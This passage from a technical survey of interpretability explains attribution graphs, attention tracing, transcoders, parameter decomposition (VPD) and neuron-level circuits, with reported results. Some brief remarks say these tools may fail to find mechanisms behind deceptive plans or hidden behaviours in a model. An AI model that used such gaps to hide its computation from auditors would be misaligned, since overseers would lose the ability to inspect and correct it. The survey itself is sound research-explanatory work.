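The formula removes the accidental connection and promotes the real one, but it also removes the inhibitory connection, because successful inhibition keeps the two features from being active together. Conversely, Ameisen and colleagues found that some connections with tiny virtual weights rank highly only because their features are so often active together.

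The averages also depend on a sample of text. If a harmful mechanism never operates in the sample, its connections all score zero, just as accidental connections do. Weighting by co-activation therefore loses the advantage that analyzing weights has over sampling text.

*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes WeightLens, a method that doesn't need a dataset. It assumes that a connection is meaningful only if it is far stronger than the others. For each feature, WeightLens lists the tokens whose vectors match the feature unusually well. It also finds unusually strong connections from earlier features and adds those features' tokens to the list. It then runs the model on the listed tokens and keeps those that activate the feature. This last step matters because the threshold for connections is only three standard deviations. In a layer with 16,384 features and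 normally distributed weights, about 22 connections would pass by chance.

WeightLens described features that respond to particular tokens at least as well as existing methods did, without using a language model to write the descriptions. It could therefore suggest what would activate some features that stay inactive throughout a sample. It can't describe features that depend on context. A transcoder, like a sparse dictionary, may also lack features for mechanisms that its training text never activated.

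CircuitLens, from the same researchers, handles context-dependent features and does use a dataset. It traces which earlier tokens activated a feature, which attention heads carried their effect, and which output tokens the feature then affected. It groups a feature's examples by the circuit behind them, so a feature with two unrelated causes gets two descriptions, which a language model then combines.

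### Why attention heads attend where they do

Freezing attention simplifies the arithmetic but leaves out part of the computation. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The original attribution graphs show only that information came from the earlier "Sally", not why the heads attended to that word, which is the whole induction mechanism.

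Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, add this step. A head's attention score multiplies information from the token that attends by information from the token it attends to. If each token's residual stream is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i b_j \,(u_i^\top W_{QK} v_j) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

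Here *a* and *u* are the activations and vectors of features at the attending token, *b* and *v* are those at the other token, and *W* is a fixed matrix for the head. The largest terms show which pairs of features most increased the head's attention to the other token.

The researchers also had to find which attention heads carried each edge. In GPT-2 small, an effect that crosses five layers can pass through one of 12 heads or skip attention at each layer, which allows 13⁵ (about 371,000) routes. They therefore replaced the transcoders with sparse dictionaries on the residual stream at every layer. This made each edge cross only one layer, but effects through the MLP layers were no longer linear.

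In the "Sally" example, one set of heads moved the information "the last word was Aunt" onto the first "Sally". Other heads then searched from the second "Aunt" for the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed the matching features from those heads' inputs, the model predicted generic names for aunts. They had to intervene on 3% to 10% of all heads to get this effect, but fewer than half as many when they held the other heads' attention fixed, which suggests self-repair.

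For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the heads attended to tokens with active "correct answer" features. Moving those features to another option changed the model's answer. But error nodes hid most of what activated the features, so the researchers could not explain how the model recognized the right answer. Lieberum and colleagues had left the same step out of their study of Chinchilla.

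The method also revealed a mechanism nobody had predicted. In the test of whether a banana is yellow, some heads attended to "banana" when the stated colour fitted, and others when it didn't. The model didn't seem to compute the banana's colour and compare it with the stated one. The same heads played the same roles for "18+5=23", which is better evidence of a reusable part than overlap alone.

The formula explains a score, but a head divides its attention among all the tokens, so a full explanation must also cover why the other tokens received less. Kamath and colleagues can find such effects only by manual inspection. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) instead divide the space in which heads compare tokens into a few interpretable parts in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. They say that the field still lacks tools to explain attention.

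### Labelling and grouping the nodes

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) reports that an experienced person takes about two hours to read the graph for one prompt. The paper automates the grouping of features for Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with 2 billion parameters. A language model writes four or five variations on the original prompt, and fixed rules sort each feature by how it responds to them. On the Dallas prompt, for example, one feature was active on "is" and looked like a detector for that word. Across the variations, it was active on whatever word came just before "capital", so its role was to promote "capital" as the next word.

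The method placed 458 of the graph's 1,182 features into eight groups. The researchers tested the labels by suppressing the groups for one answer, amplifying those for another, and checking whether the model switched answers. With Dallas as the target, the model switched for 40 of 49 other states, compared with 38 when a person had labelled the groups. Choosing features by influence alone worked for at most six states. The next table covers all the pairs in four kinds of question.

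| Question | Pairs | Switched, labelled groups | Switched, random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The researchers searched for the best combination of groups and the best strength for each pair, so the percentages show what the groups can do under favourable conditions. The comparison with random features is still fair, because the researchers gave those a similar search. All four kinds of question also have the same two-step form.

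A correct feature label may not predict the feature's effect. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), two features were both active on the word "green" when the model answered a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. TWERA showed that the second feature mostly acted on features for numerical colour codes, and suppressing it did change the answer to a question about the code for green.

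The researchers then asked a language model to pick out the effective feature in each of ten groups of lookalikes. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5, it scored 0.446 using the usual descriptions and 0.355 with the TWERA connections added. The gain is modest, the test was small, and the automatic labels remain an unreliable guide to what a feature causes.

### Open tools and larger open models

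Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for building attribution graphs and a website for exploring them. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath reported more than 7,000 graphs on the site within months. Training the transcoders still requires a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 5 million features for a 9-billion-parameter model would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip.

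*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit et al., 2026) provides open code for training cross-layer transcoders. The team trained one with about a million features for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model in 17 hours on eight H100s. They report replacement scores of about 0.8, although the transcoders miss 20% to 30% of the variation in the MLP outputs. Their attribution graphs still hold attention patterns fixed.

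Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used ordinary transcoders on Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Given the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", the largest model had active "accountant" features before it produced "an". Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely where it was correct, but had almost no effect where the correct word was "a", which is more common.

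In rhyming couplets, however, the Qwen models seldom planned far ahead, whereas Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned its rhymes in about half of the poems they examined. Researchers therefore can't assume that a mechanism listed for one model should also be listed for another.

### Sparse models with bridges

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried replacing the whole transformer, attention included. They trained small models from scratch while keeping nearly all of the weights at zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. On simple tasks in Python code, the resulting circuits were much smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The circuit that chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark was small enough for a person to follow every connection. But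 sparse models need far more computing power than ordinary ones of similar ability.

The researchers also trained sparse models with "bridges" to an existing dense model in order to study the dense model. A bridge is a pair of maps that translate between the two models' internal activity at a given layer. Training encourages good predictions even when a run starts in one model and switches to the other partway through. A researcher can then change a unit in the sparse model and send the change across the bridge to see whether the dense model's output shifts as expected.

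The early results covered a few tasks in small models. Unlike transcoders, bridges include attention in the explanation, but the sparse model could still reach its predictions differently from the dense one.

### The same output by a different route

A substitute such as a transcoder is trained to produce the right values, whatever mechanism it uses. Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a transcoder with no error on its training text could use a different mechanism from the original model, and might then fail on unusual inputs. Addition may be an example. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometry, but transcoder graphs show something closer to a lookup table, with separate features for particular combinations of digits. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath conclude that transcoders can "shatter" such geometric structure,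 because their training preserves information but not shape.

Ameisen and colleagues made the same change inside the original model and the corrected replacement, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Their directions agreed less with each further layer, and their sizes diverged even more. Larger transcoders did slightly worse. In a separate test on 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. Long chains in a graph therefore need testing, although short links are fairly trustworthy.

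Matching the replacement model's outputs more closely to the original's doesn't necessarily improve the graph. In the joint report, further training on GPT-2 cut the KL divergence between the replacement model and the original from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

The average reconstruction error was 11.5% for the largest transcoder on the research model and 21.7% for the one on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The error can be far larger on the inputs that matter most for safety. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, the model refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

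The graphs also show only active features, although a model's answer can depend on a feature being inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for familiar names suppress features that would make the model decline to answer. To find the suppressed features, the researchers had to compare prompts about a famous person and an invented one, although the method was supposed to make such paired prompts unnecessary.

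A larger transcoder reduces the error but divides the model into narrower features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature was active on fewer of the prompts as the transcoder got larger. A list of circuits built from such features would therefore grow with the transcoder, even though the model stayed the same. Some researchers avoid a trained substitute by building graphs from the model's own neurons or by dividing its weights into parts.

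## Decomposing the parameters of a whole model

Training stores what a model learns in its weights. Parameter decomposition divides those weights into parts that add up to the originals, so that the model needs only a few of the parts on any one input. A transcoder imitates a layer with a different kind of network, which may compute the same output differently. Removing some parts of the decomposed weights, by contrast, leaves a network of the original design, with the same attention and neurons. Parameter decomposition works on attention layers as well as MLP layers, and researchers don't have to choose a behaviour to study first.

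A model might not need all its weights for a given input. Suppose a weight matrix doubles the first number in its input and triples the second. On the input (1, 0), deleting the part that triples the second number would leave the output unchanged. In a real model, the useful parts rarely correspond to single weights or neurons, so an algorithm has to learn them.

### From attributions to random removal

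*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), the first method of this line. APD trains a set of parameter components, each of which has a value for every weight in the network. On each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters, then runs the network with the sum of the top *k* components as its weights. Training pushes this reduced network to match the original's output, all the components to sum to the original weights, and each component to be simple. Apollo Research reported that APD largely recovered the known mechanisms of a few toy networks, but only after a lot of tuning, and that it still mixed some mechanisms together.

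Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, identified three obstacles to using APD on larger networks. Every component takes as much memory as the whole network, the researcher has to guess *k* in advance, and gradients are often poor estimates of importance. Their method, SPD, works with much smaller pieces of single weight matrices. It trains a second network to predict which pieces the original network needs for a given input, and checks the predictions by removing random amounts of the other pieces. SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all of APD's toy networks and in two harder ones on which APD had failed. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) then extended SPD to small transformers.

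A related method decomposes gradients instead of weights. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) computes the gradient, with respect to the weights, of the divergence between a model's output on one input and a reference output. It then learns a set of low-rank directions in weight space such that the gradient for any pair of inputs can be reconstructed from a few of them. *Gradient Atoms* later applied a similar idea to training documents. Directions learned this way describe how the output responds to small changes around the current weights. They don't have to add up to the weights, so they can't be used as a full list of what the weights contain.

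### How adversarial parameter decomposition works

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, made the approach work on a small language model with a method called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). Each round of training has five steps:

1. Write every weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, called subcomponents.
2. Run the original model on some text, and have a second network predict which subcomponents the model needs at each token.
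3. Remove the other subcomponents by random amounts and measure how far the output moves from the original model's.
4. Search for the most damaging way to remove them, and measure again.
5. Adjust the subcomponents and the second network to reduce the damage while marking fewer subcomponents as needed.

Each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix, the simplest kind there is. It measures how far the input points in one direction, *v*, and writes that multiple of another direction, *u*. A weight matrix *W* is then

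$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

where Δ is whatever the subcomponents fail to cover. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, which allows for mechanisms in superposition.

The second network gives each subcomponent a causal importance *g* between 0 and 1 at every token. This number limits how much of the subcomponent a test may remove. The test multiplies the subcomponent by

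$$m = g + (1-g)\,r, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1$$

If *g* is 1, the multiplier is always 1 and the subcomponent stays intact. If *g* is 0, the multiplier can be anything from 0 to 1. If *g* is 0.6, a test can remove at most 40% of the subcomponent. The remainder Δ always has an importance of 0, so the model should work with or without it.

SPD picks *r* at random, which tests typical removals but almost never finds rare, damaging ones. Suppose the output fails only when 20 particular subcomponents are more than half removed and 20 others are more than half present. A random draw would meet these conditions about once in a trillion tries. VPD therefore also uses gradients to search for the values of *r* that change the output most. When Bushnaq and colleagues left out this search, an attacker could make the decomposed model's predictions worse than random by removing only subcomponents marked as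 unneeded.

The training objective adds up five terms. Their coefficients differ enormously because the terms are on different scales.

| Term | What it penalizes | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Change in output under the most damaging removal found | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Change in output under random removal | 0.5 |
| Importance minimality | Marking many subcomponents as needed | 0.0002 |
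| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that many tokens need | 0.0001 |
| Size of the remainder | Weights that the subcomponents don't cover | 10,000,000 |

The importance minimality loss sums each importance *g* raised to a power that falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the loss at first but about 0.4 by the end, which discourages small leftover values.

Frequency minimality discourages a single subcomponent from serving two unrelated purposes. Suppose one subcomponent is needed on 500 tokens, 250 for each purpose. Splitting it in two doesn't change the importance penalty, because the total is still 500. The frequency term, however, multiplies each subcomponent's count by the base-2 logarithm of one plus that count. Splitting lowers this term from 500 × log₂ 501, or about 4,480, to 2 × 250 × log₂ 251, or about 3,990, so training favours the split.

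### A lookup table that passes the easy test

A simpler test would remove all the unneeded parts at once and check that the output stays the same. Bushnaq and colleagues explain why this isn't enough by describing a hypothetical decomposition with one part for every training example. Each part makes the network give the right output on its own example and counts as needed only on that example. One more part makes everything sum to the original weights. This decomposition passes the simpler test perfectly, even though it is only a lookup table of the training data.

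For example, suppose a network has a single weight of 2, so it doubles its input, and there are three training examples. The spurious decomposition gives each example its own part with a weight of 2, then adds a fourth part with a weight of −4 so that the weights sum to 2.

| Parts present on the first example | Total weight | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 2 | Yes |
| Only the first example's part | 2 | Yes |
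| The first and second examples' parts | 4 | No |
| The first example's part and the −4 | −2 | No |

The network works when all the parts are present and when only the needed one is, but fails when the unneeded parts are only partly removed. VPD rules out this decomposition by requiring the output to be preserved when unneeded parts are removed in any combination, fully or partially.

The same requirement is meant to let researchers merge explanations. Suppose one set of subcomponents explains how the model closes a bracket in one text, and a second set explains how it chooses a pronoun in a different text. Keeping both sets should still give the right output on both texts, because the extra subcomponents in each case are just unneeded parts left in place. Researchers could combine explanations of single inputs into a general explanation of bracket closing, then add other behaviours until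 they had explained the whole model. Ordinary circuit searches don't support this, because a circuit that works alone can fail when components are added.

Merging preserves the right outputs but doesn't guarantee that the merged explanation includes backups. If either of two subcomponents is enough to produce an answer, VPD can mark one as needed and the other as unneeded. Every combination that includes the first still works, so the decomposition satisfies the condition. The second stays on the list of subcomponents, but the explanation of that input omits it.

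### Ten thousand parts of a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on the Pile, then decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices. They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use. The model needed an average of 205 at each token, about 2% of those in use.

They measured how well the model predicts text with only some of its subcomponents. To put the losses in context, they also reported "pretraining compute recovered", which is 10% if the reduced model predicts text as well as the original did a tenth of the way through its training.

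| What the model keeps | Prediction loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the original model) | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Needed subcomponents, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Subcomponents with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each subcomponent multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
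| Subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The two measures give different impressions because a model improves quickly at the start of training and slowly afterwards. Keeping only the subcomponents with importance above 0 raises the loss by 0.23, so the typical probability given to the right token falls by about a fifth. The original model spent almost 90% of its training lowering its loss by the last 0.23.

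The sparse dictionary for GPT-4 recovered about 10% when it replaced a single layer, so 8% to 27% for nearly a whole model looks good by comparison. Bushnaq and colleagues caution that this comparison assumes both models used their training with similar efficiency. The models also differ vastly in size.

The results are much worse under an adversarial search that removes only subcomponents marked as unneeded. The next table shows the resulting KL divergence from the original model.

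| Steps of the search | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 0.83 | 1.35 | 3.84 | 25.3 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so after 160 steps the attacked model is far worse than this uniform model.

Bushnaq and colleagues want better robustness than this but argue that perfect robustness is too strict a requirement. If a model has many circuits in superposition, the idle ones each add a little noise, which mostly cancels. Suppose 10,000 idle subcomponents each add or subtract 0.01 from a logit, with random signs. Their total would typically have a magnitude of about 1. An attacker who kept only the positive ones could raise the total to about 50, although the model wasn't using any of them.

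To limit this kind of exploitation, the tests required the search to use the same removals on all 128 texts in a batch. A search restricted this way can't easily adapt to the noise in a single text, so its success probably reflects systematic errors in the decomposition as well. Nobody yet knows how robust a decomposition has to be before explanations of single inputs merge reliably. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest judging robustness against the removals people would realistically make when studying or editing a model. That standard is reasonable for editing, but an auditor looking for a hidden mechanism can't know in advance which removals will matter.

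### Attention spread across heads

Most subcomponents of the attention layers extend over several heads, which matters because the heads in a layer can share a computation that no single head performs. Attention scores also split into contributions from pairs of subcomponents, one from the query matrix (which represents the information sought for a token) and one from the key matrix (which represents the information available from other tokens).

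In the second layer, one such pair is active on almost every token and mainly directs attention to recent tokens. It does this in several heads, though an analysis by heads would identify only one of them as a "previous token head". Subtracting the pair's contribution removes the attention to recent tokens in the other heads too. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the pair's query subcomponent from the model, attention to recent tokens fell sharply, while removing any other query subcomponent had little effect.

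### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained transcoders on the same model and replaced all four MLP layers at once. VPD gave a smaller rise in prediction loss than ordinary or cross-layer transcoders with a similar number of active units. This held whether they counted units per matrix, units per MLP layer or active parameters. But VPD had an advantage in this comparison because it trains directly on the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to reproduce each layer's activity.

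When the team trained transcoders on the final output as well, VPD no longer did better in every comparison. Results now depended on whether each transcoder received the original model's activity as input or activity that already contained errors from earlier replacements. The table gives the rise in loss for transcoders that each replace one layer.

| Method | Tested on original activity | Tested with errors passed on |
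|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activity | As low as 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with errors passed on | 1.6 to 2.2 | As low as 0.32 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The best transcoders beat VPD under the conditions they were trained for but failed badly under the others. They had apparently learned to compensate for particular errors instead of imitating each layer. Under matched training, VPD's advantage is therefore that it performs consistently across conditions, which is arguably more useful for explaining a model than a slightly lower loss.

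The subcomponents were also about as easy to interpret as the features of transcoders with standard training. To test this, the researchers gave a language model several examples on which a subcomponent mattered and one on which it didn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. VPD matched the transcoders only after the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. They defend this cutoff because it barely changes the decomposed model's predictions.

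VPD largely avoids the splitting that makes features narrower as a transcoder grows. When the team varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, between 6,500 and 7,000 were active at least once per million tokens in every run. The number of active transcoder features, by contrast, grew roughly in proportion to the number available.

The parts can differ between runs even when their number is stable. The researchers repeated the decomposition with different random starting points and matched each subcomponent to its closest counterpart in another run. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.48 for the directions that subcomponents write, 0.52 for those they read, and 0.28 for whole subcomponents. Features of ordinary transcoders with standard training scored 0.81, while those of transcoders trained on the final output scored 0.44,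 closer to VPD.

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have a range of equally valid decompositions. If so, two auditors could each produce a list of about 7,000 parts and disagree about most of them. The comparison of directions doesn't test whether the two lists would predict the same effects of interventions.

### A princess, a prince and a bracket

The decomposition gives a list of parts, and circuits show how those parts work together on a prompt. To find a circuit, the researchers choose one prediction and recalculate the importances to treat as few subcomponents as possible as necessary for it. They then use gradients to estimate how strongly each remaining subcomponent affects later ones.

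On the prompt "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The team searched for the circuit behind this prediction in two ways. The first search tested only whether the chosen subcomponents worked by themselves, and produced a circuit of six subcomponents. The second also required the prediction to hold under random and worst-case removal of the other subcomponents, and produced a circuit of 150. The table shows the probability of "her" for each circuit.

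| Circuit | By itself | With random removal of the rest | With worst-case removal of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 subcomponents | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |
| 150 subcomponents | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents form two paths. On one, the first MLP layer picks out a female attribute from "princess", and the last attention layer carries it to "lost". Removing the final subcomponent on this path from the full model changes the model's top prediction to "his". On the other path, the third MLP layer responds to the verb "lost" and raises the probability of pronouns. The two strongest paths in the larger circuit are almost the same as these two.

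The matching prompt about a prince gave a circuit of 160 subcomponents, 95 of which also appeared at the same positions in the princess circuit. The subcomponents in a six-part version of the prince circuit were less specific to gender. With only those six active, the model predicted "his" for the princess prompt. This suggests that the model predicts a male pronoun unless something indicates otherwise.

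The small circuits leave out whatever suppresses competing answers, so they are less complete explanations than they appear. They also overstate the model's confidence, since six subcomponents alone give "her" a much higher probability than the whole model does.

A second case shows how testing a circuit in isolation can mislead. The model gives ">" a probability of 0.547 as the next token after "< u , v", and the more demanding search found a circuit of 158 subcomponents. Removing the outputs of the second attention layer at the final position lowered the probability of ">" to 0.015 in the full model, so that layer matters. With the same outputs removed, the circuit running by itself still gave ">" a probability of about 1. That probability fell, to 0.021, only under worst-case removal of everything outside the circuit.

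Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that most existing methods for finding circuits probably underestimate how many parts are involved, because they don't use worst-case removal. Their evidence supports this concern, which fits the finding that GPT-2 small has many sparse circuits for the same task. But the evidence comes from a few prompts in one small model, and the larger circuits may include too many parts. Some of their roughly 150 subcomponents may count as needed only because the worst-case attack can make otherwise harmless noise disrupt the prediction. The circuit for the princess is also incomplete, since it still loses part of its probability under attack.

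### Editing the weights by hand

If a subcomponent's description is correct, changing the subcomponent should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a subcomponent that is active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)". They replaced the direction it writes with the direction that promotes the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. A simple rule for colons would not have worked, because most colons are not part of emoticons.

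The edit worked, with some side effects. The researchers compared it with LoRA, a standard technique that trains a small low-rank addition to the weights. A LoRA trained on ten examples disturbed the text around emoticons less than the manual edit did, but disturbed other text more. A LoRA trained on 947 examples disturbed both less. The researchers had also picked emoticons because the model seemed to have subcomponents devoted to them. The experiment therefore supports their interpretation of this subcomponent more strongly than it supports parameter decomposition as a way to edit models.

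*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a later Goodfire experiment on the same model, tried to remove the model's ability to predict German by training a single number, the multiplier on one subcomponent labelled as German. Reversing the subcomponent's sign reduced German predictions to chance with little damage to English. Finding the right multiplier took only four tokens of German text, while LoRA needed 32. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the decomposition had already used a lot of German text to find the subcomponent.

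The side effects are more informative. The training objective protected only English, and LoRA usually damaged French, Spanish and Italian as well. Adjusting the subcomponent barely affected French and Spanish but damaged Italian. A closer look at the subcomponent's examples showed that it wasn't purely German. Its automatic label was therefore incomplete, an error that the edit revealed and that someone reading the list of labels would have missed.

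### The distance from a full account

VPD comes closer than most methods to an inventory of a whole model, but it omits the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions, which hold about 39 million of the 67 million parameters. The inventory also lists rank-one subcomponents, although a mechanism may need several of them in different matrices. The team wrote an algorithm that groups subcomponents when they are often needed together, but did not tune it carefully and rarely used the groups. The algorithm compares the subcomponents' importances only at the same token, so it can't join the two halves of an induction mechanism, which operate at different tokens.

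Language models labeled 10,000 subcomponents, but people traced the circuits by hand, for a few prompts. These circuits are attribution graphs, which show how strongly one subcomponent influenced another on one prompt. Bushnaq and colleagues stress that such a graph doesn't explain the computation itself. It doesn't give the rule that connects the subcomponents, so nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone.

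The gradient method can miss how subcomponents interact, even at a single neuron. Suppose a neuron outputs the amount by which its total input exceeds 1, or zero if it doesn't. If two subcomponents each add 0.7 to the input, the output is 0.4, and removing either one reduces it to zero. The gradient method gives each subcomponent an influence of 0.7, which overstates the effect of removing it and doesn't show that the output depends on having both. In a real MLP layer, thousands of neurons could combine hundreds of subcomponents in similar ways.

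The combinations may be simpler than that. The team used a crude measure of how often two subcomponents push strongly on the same neurons at the same time. Many of the strong interactions fell within groups of related subcomponents or involved a small set that interacts strongly with all the others. This suggests that researchers could study many groups separately, but the measure doesn't show which interactions affect the output.

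The amount of computation required is another obstacle. The published dimensions of the network that predicts importances imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it describes. It trained on about 13 billion tokens, compared with 52 billion for the model. By the usual rule that training computation is proportional to parameters times tokens, training this network alone took about twice as much computation as training the original model. The ratio may fall with scale, but if it stays near this level, decomposing a leading model would take more computation than training it.

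The team's post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* nevertheless calls the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Sharkey, a member of the team, has also worked with Vigouroux on an alternative that needs fewer resources. Their paper, *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, describes full decomposition of large models as resource-intensive and risky. Their method finds only the subcomponents that handle chosen inputs and leaves everything else to one large catch-all component. They used it to extract the part of a small transformer that handles CSS, the code that styles web pages. This makes the method more practical, but a person must again choose what to look for, which removes the main attraction for anyone who wants a complete list.

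A reader who commented on the announcement raised a problem that more computing power wouldn't solve. VPD separates mechanisms by finding that different tokens need different parts, but the mechanisms that matter most for safety, such as those behind a deceptive plan, might be active on a large share of tokens. The mathematics supports this objection in the extreme case where two mechanisms in the same matrix are both needed on every token. There are then many ways to write their sum as two rank-one pieces, and all five terms of the objective can be the same for each, so training would not favour the true pair.

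VPD may not isolate mechanisms that are almost never active, because it learns how to divide the weights from the text it trains on. If nothing in that text triggers a behaviour, the weights behind it count as unneeded everywhere, and nothing in the training encourages grouping them into a recognizable part. Those weights must still be somewhere among the subcomponents and the remainder, which sum to the original weights, whereas a transcoder may leave them out altogether.

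## Neurons as the units of a whole-model account

Researchers have to train a second network to get transcoder features or parameter subcomponents, and repeated runs give partly different units. A model's own neurons require no extra training and are the same for everyone who studies that model. In 2025 and 2026, several teams argued that the field had given up on neurons too early.

### Why researchers left neurons

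Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list three reasons for the move to learned features. A neuron often responds to unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in *Zoom In* responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Representations also seem to change from one layer to the next, which would make neurons in different layers hard to compare. Finally, recalling a single fact seems to involve many neurons.

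Early attempts to label neurons also went badly. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls two results from 2023. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a one-layer model from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Cammarata's own project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

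Superposition offered an explanation for polysemantic neurons. If a network represents more features than it has dimensions, placing them wherever they interfere least, the meanings that share a neuron are an arbitrary selection, and researchers have to untangle them before they can study anything else. But *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. Suppose a network with two neurons represents "red" as the activations (1, 1) and "round" as (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both properties, but there is no superposition, because the network has only two features in two dimensions, at right angles to each other but not aligned with the neurons.

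### How a neuron reads and writes

In most current language models, a neuron takes two weighted sums of the residual stream, called the gate (*g*) and the up-projection (*u*). Its activation is

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g) \times u, \qquad \text{SiLU}(g) = \frac{g}{1+e^{-g}}$$

The neuron then adds *a* times a fixed output vector to the residual stream. The input side determines when the neuron is active, and the output vector determines what it contributes. The invented values below show how the gate works.

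| Gate *g* | Up-projection *u* | SiLU(*g*) | Activation *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3.93 | 11.8 |
| 4 | −3 | 3.93 | −11.8 |
| −4 | 3 | −0.07 | −0.2 |

The neuron does almost nothing when its gate is negative. When the gate is open, the neuron can add its output vector or subtract it, depending on the sign of *u*. Researchers call adding and subtracting the output vector the neuron's positive and negative poles. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) shows that each pole, when strongly active, responds mainly to a single direction in the residual stream. The two directions are roughly at right angles, so the poles can have unrelated functions, and recent studies count them as separate units.

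Arguments for using neurons as the units of explanation often conflate three claims that each need different evidence: that people can describe what a neuron does, that they can trace a behaviour through a circuit of neurons, and that they can combine such explanations to predict what the whole model will do.

### Tracing a behaviour through neurons

Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, provided the main evidence on circuits in November 2025. According to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage by measuring the output of the whole MLP layer, which mixes the contributions of all its neurons. Measuring each neuron's activation before this mixing gave circuits about 100 times smaller.

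The team also changed how it estimated a neuron's importance. The averaged gradients used in EAP-IG and similar methods are slow to compute and can be noisy in deep models. The new method, RelP, holds attention and normalization fixed, as attribution graphs do, and also fixes part of the gate. The rest of the calculation is then simple enough for a single backward pass. When two quantities are multiplied, each gets half the credit, so the scores in each layer add up to the same total.

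They tested this on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, with sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars". About 200 neurons were enough to preserve almost all of the model's preference for the right verb form when every other neuron was held at its average. Ablating those 200 removed almost all of the preference. Circuits built from sparse dictionary features needed a similar number of units. The 200 neurons are about 0.04% of the model's 458,752, although the test left attention intact.

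The connections were much less sparse. The researchers needed roughly 100,000 edges among the 1,000 most important neurons to keep just over 80% of the preference. That is too many for a person to follow, even though someone could read 200 descriptions in an afternoon.

The team also traced the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, this time in the chat version of the model. The search returned 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, which matched the steps that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For five of the six groups, strengthening, suppressing or reversing the group changed the model's answer as expected. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. In most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron made the model answer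 with the state instead of its capital.

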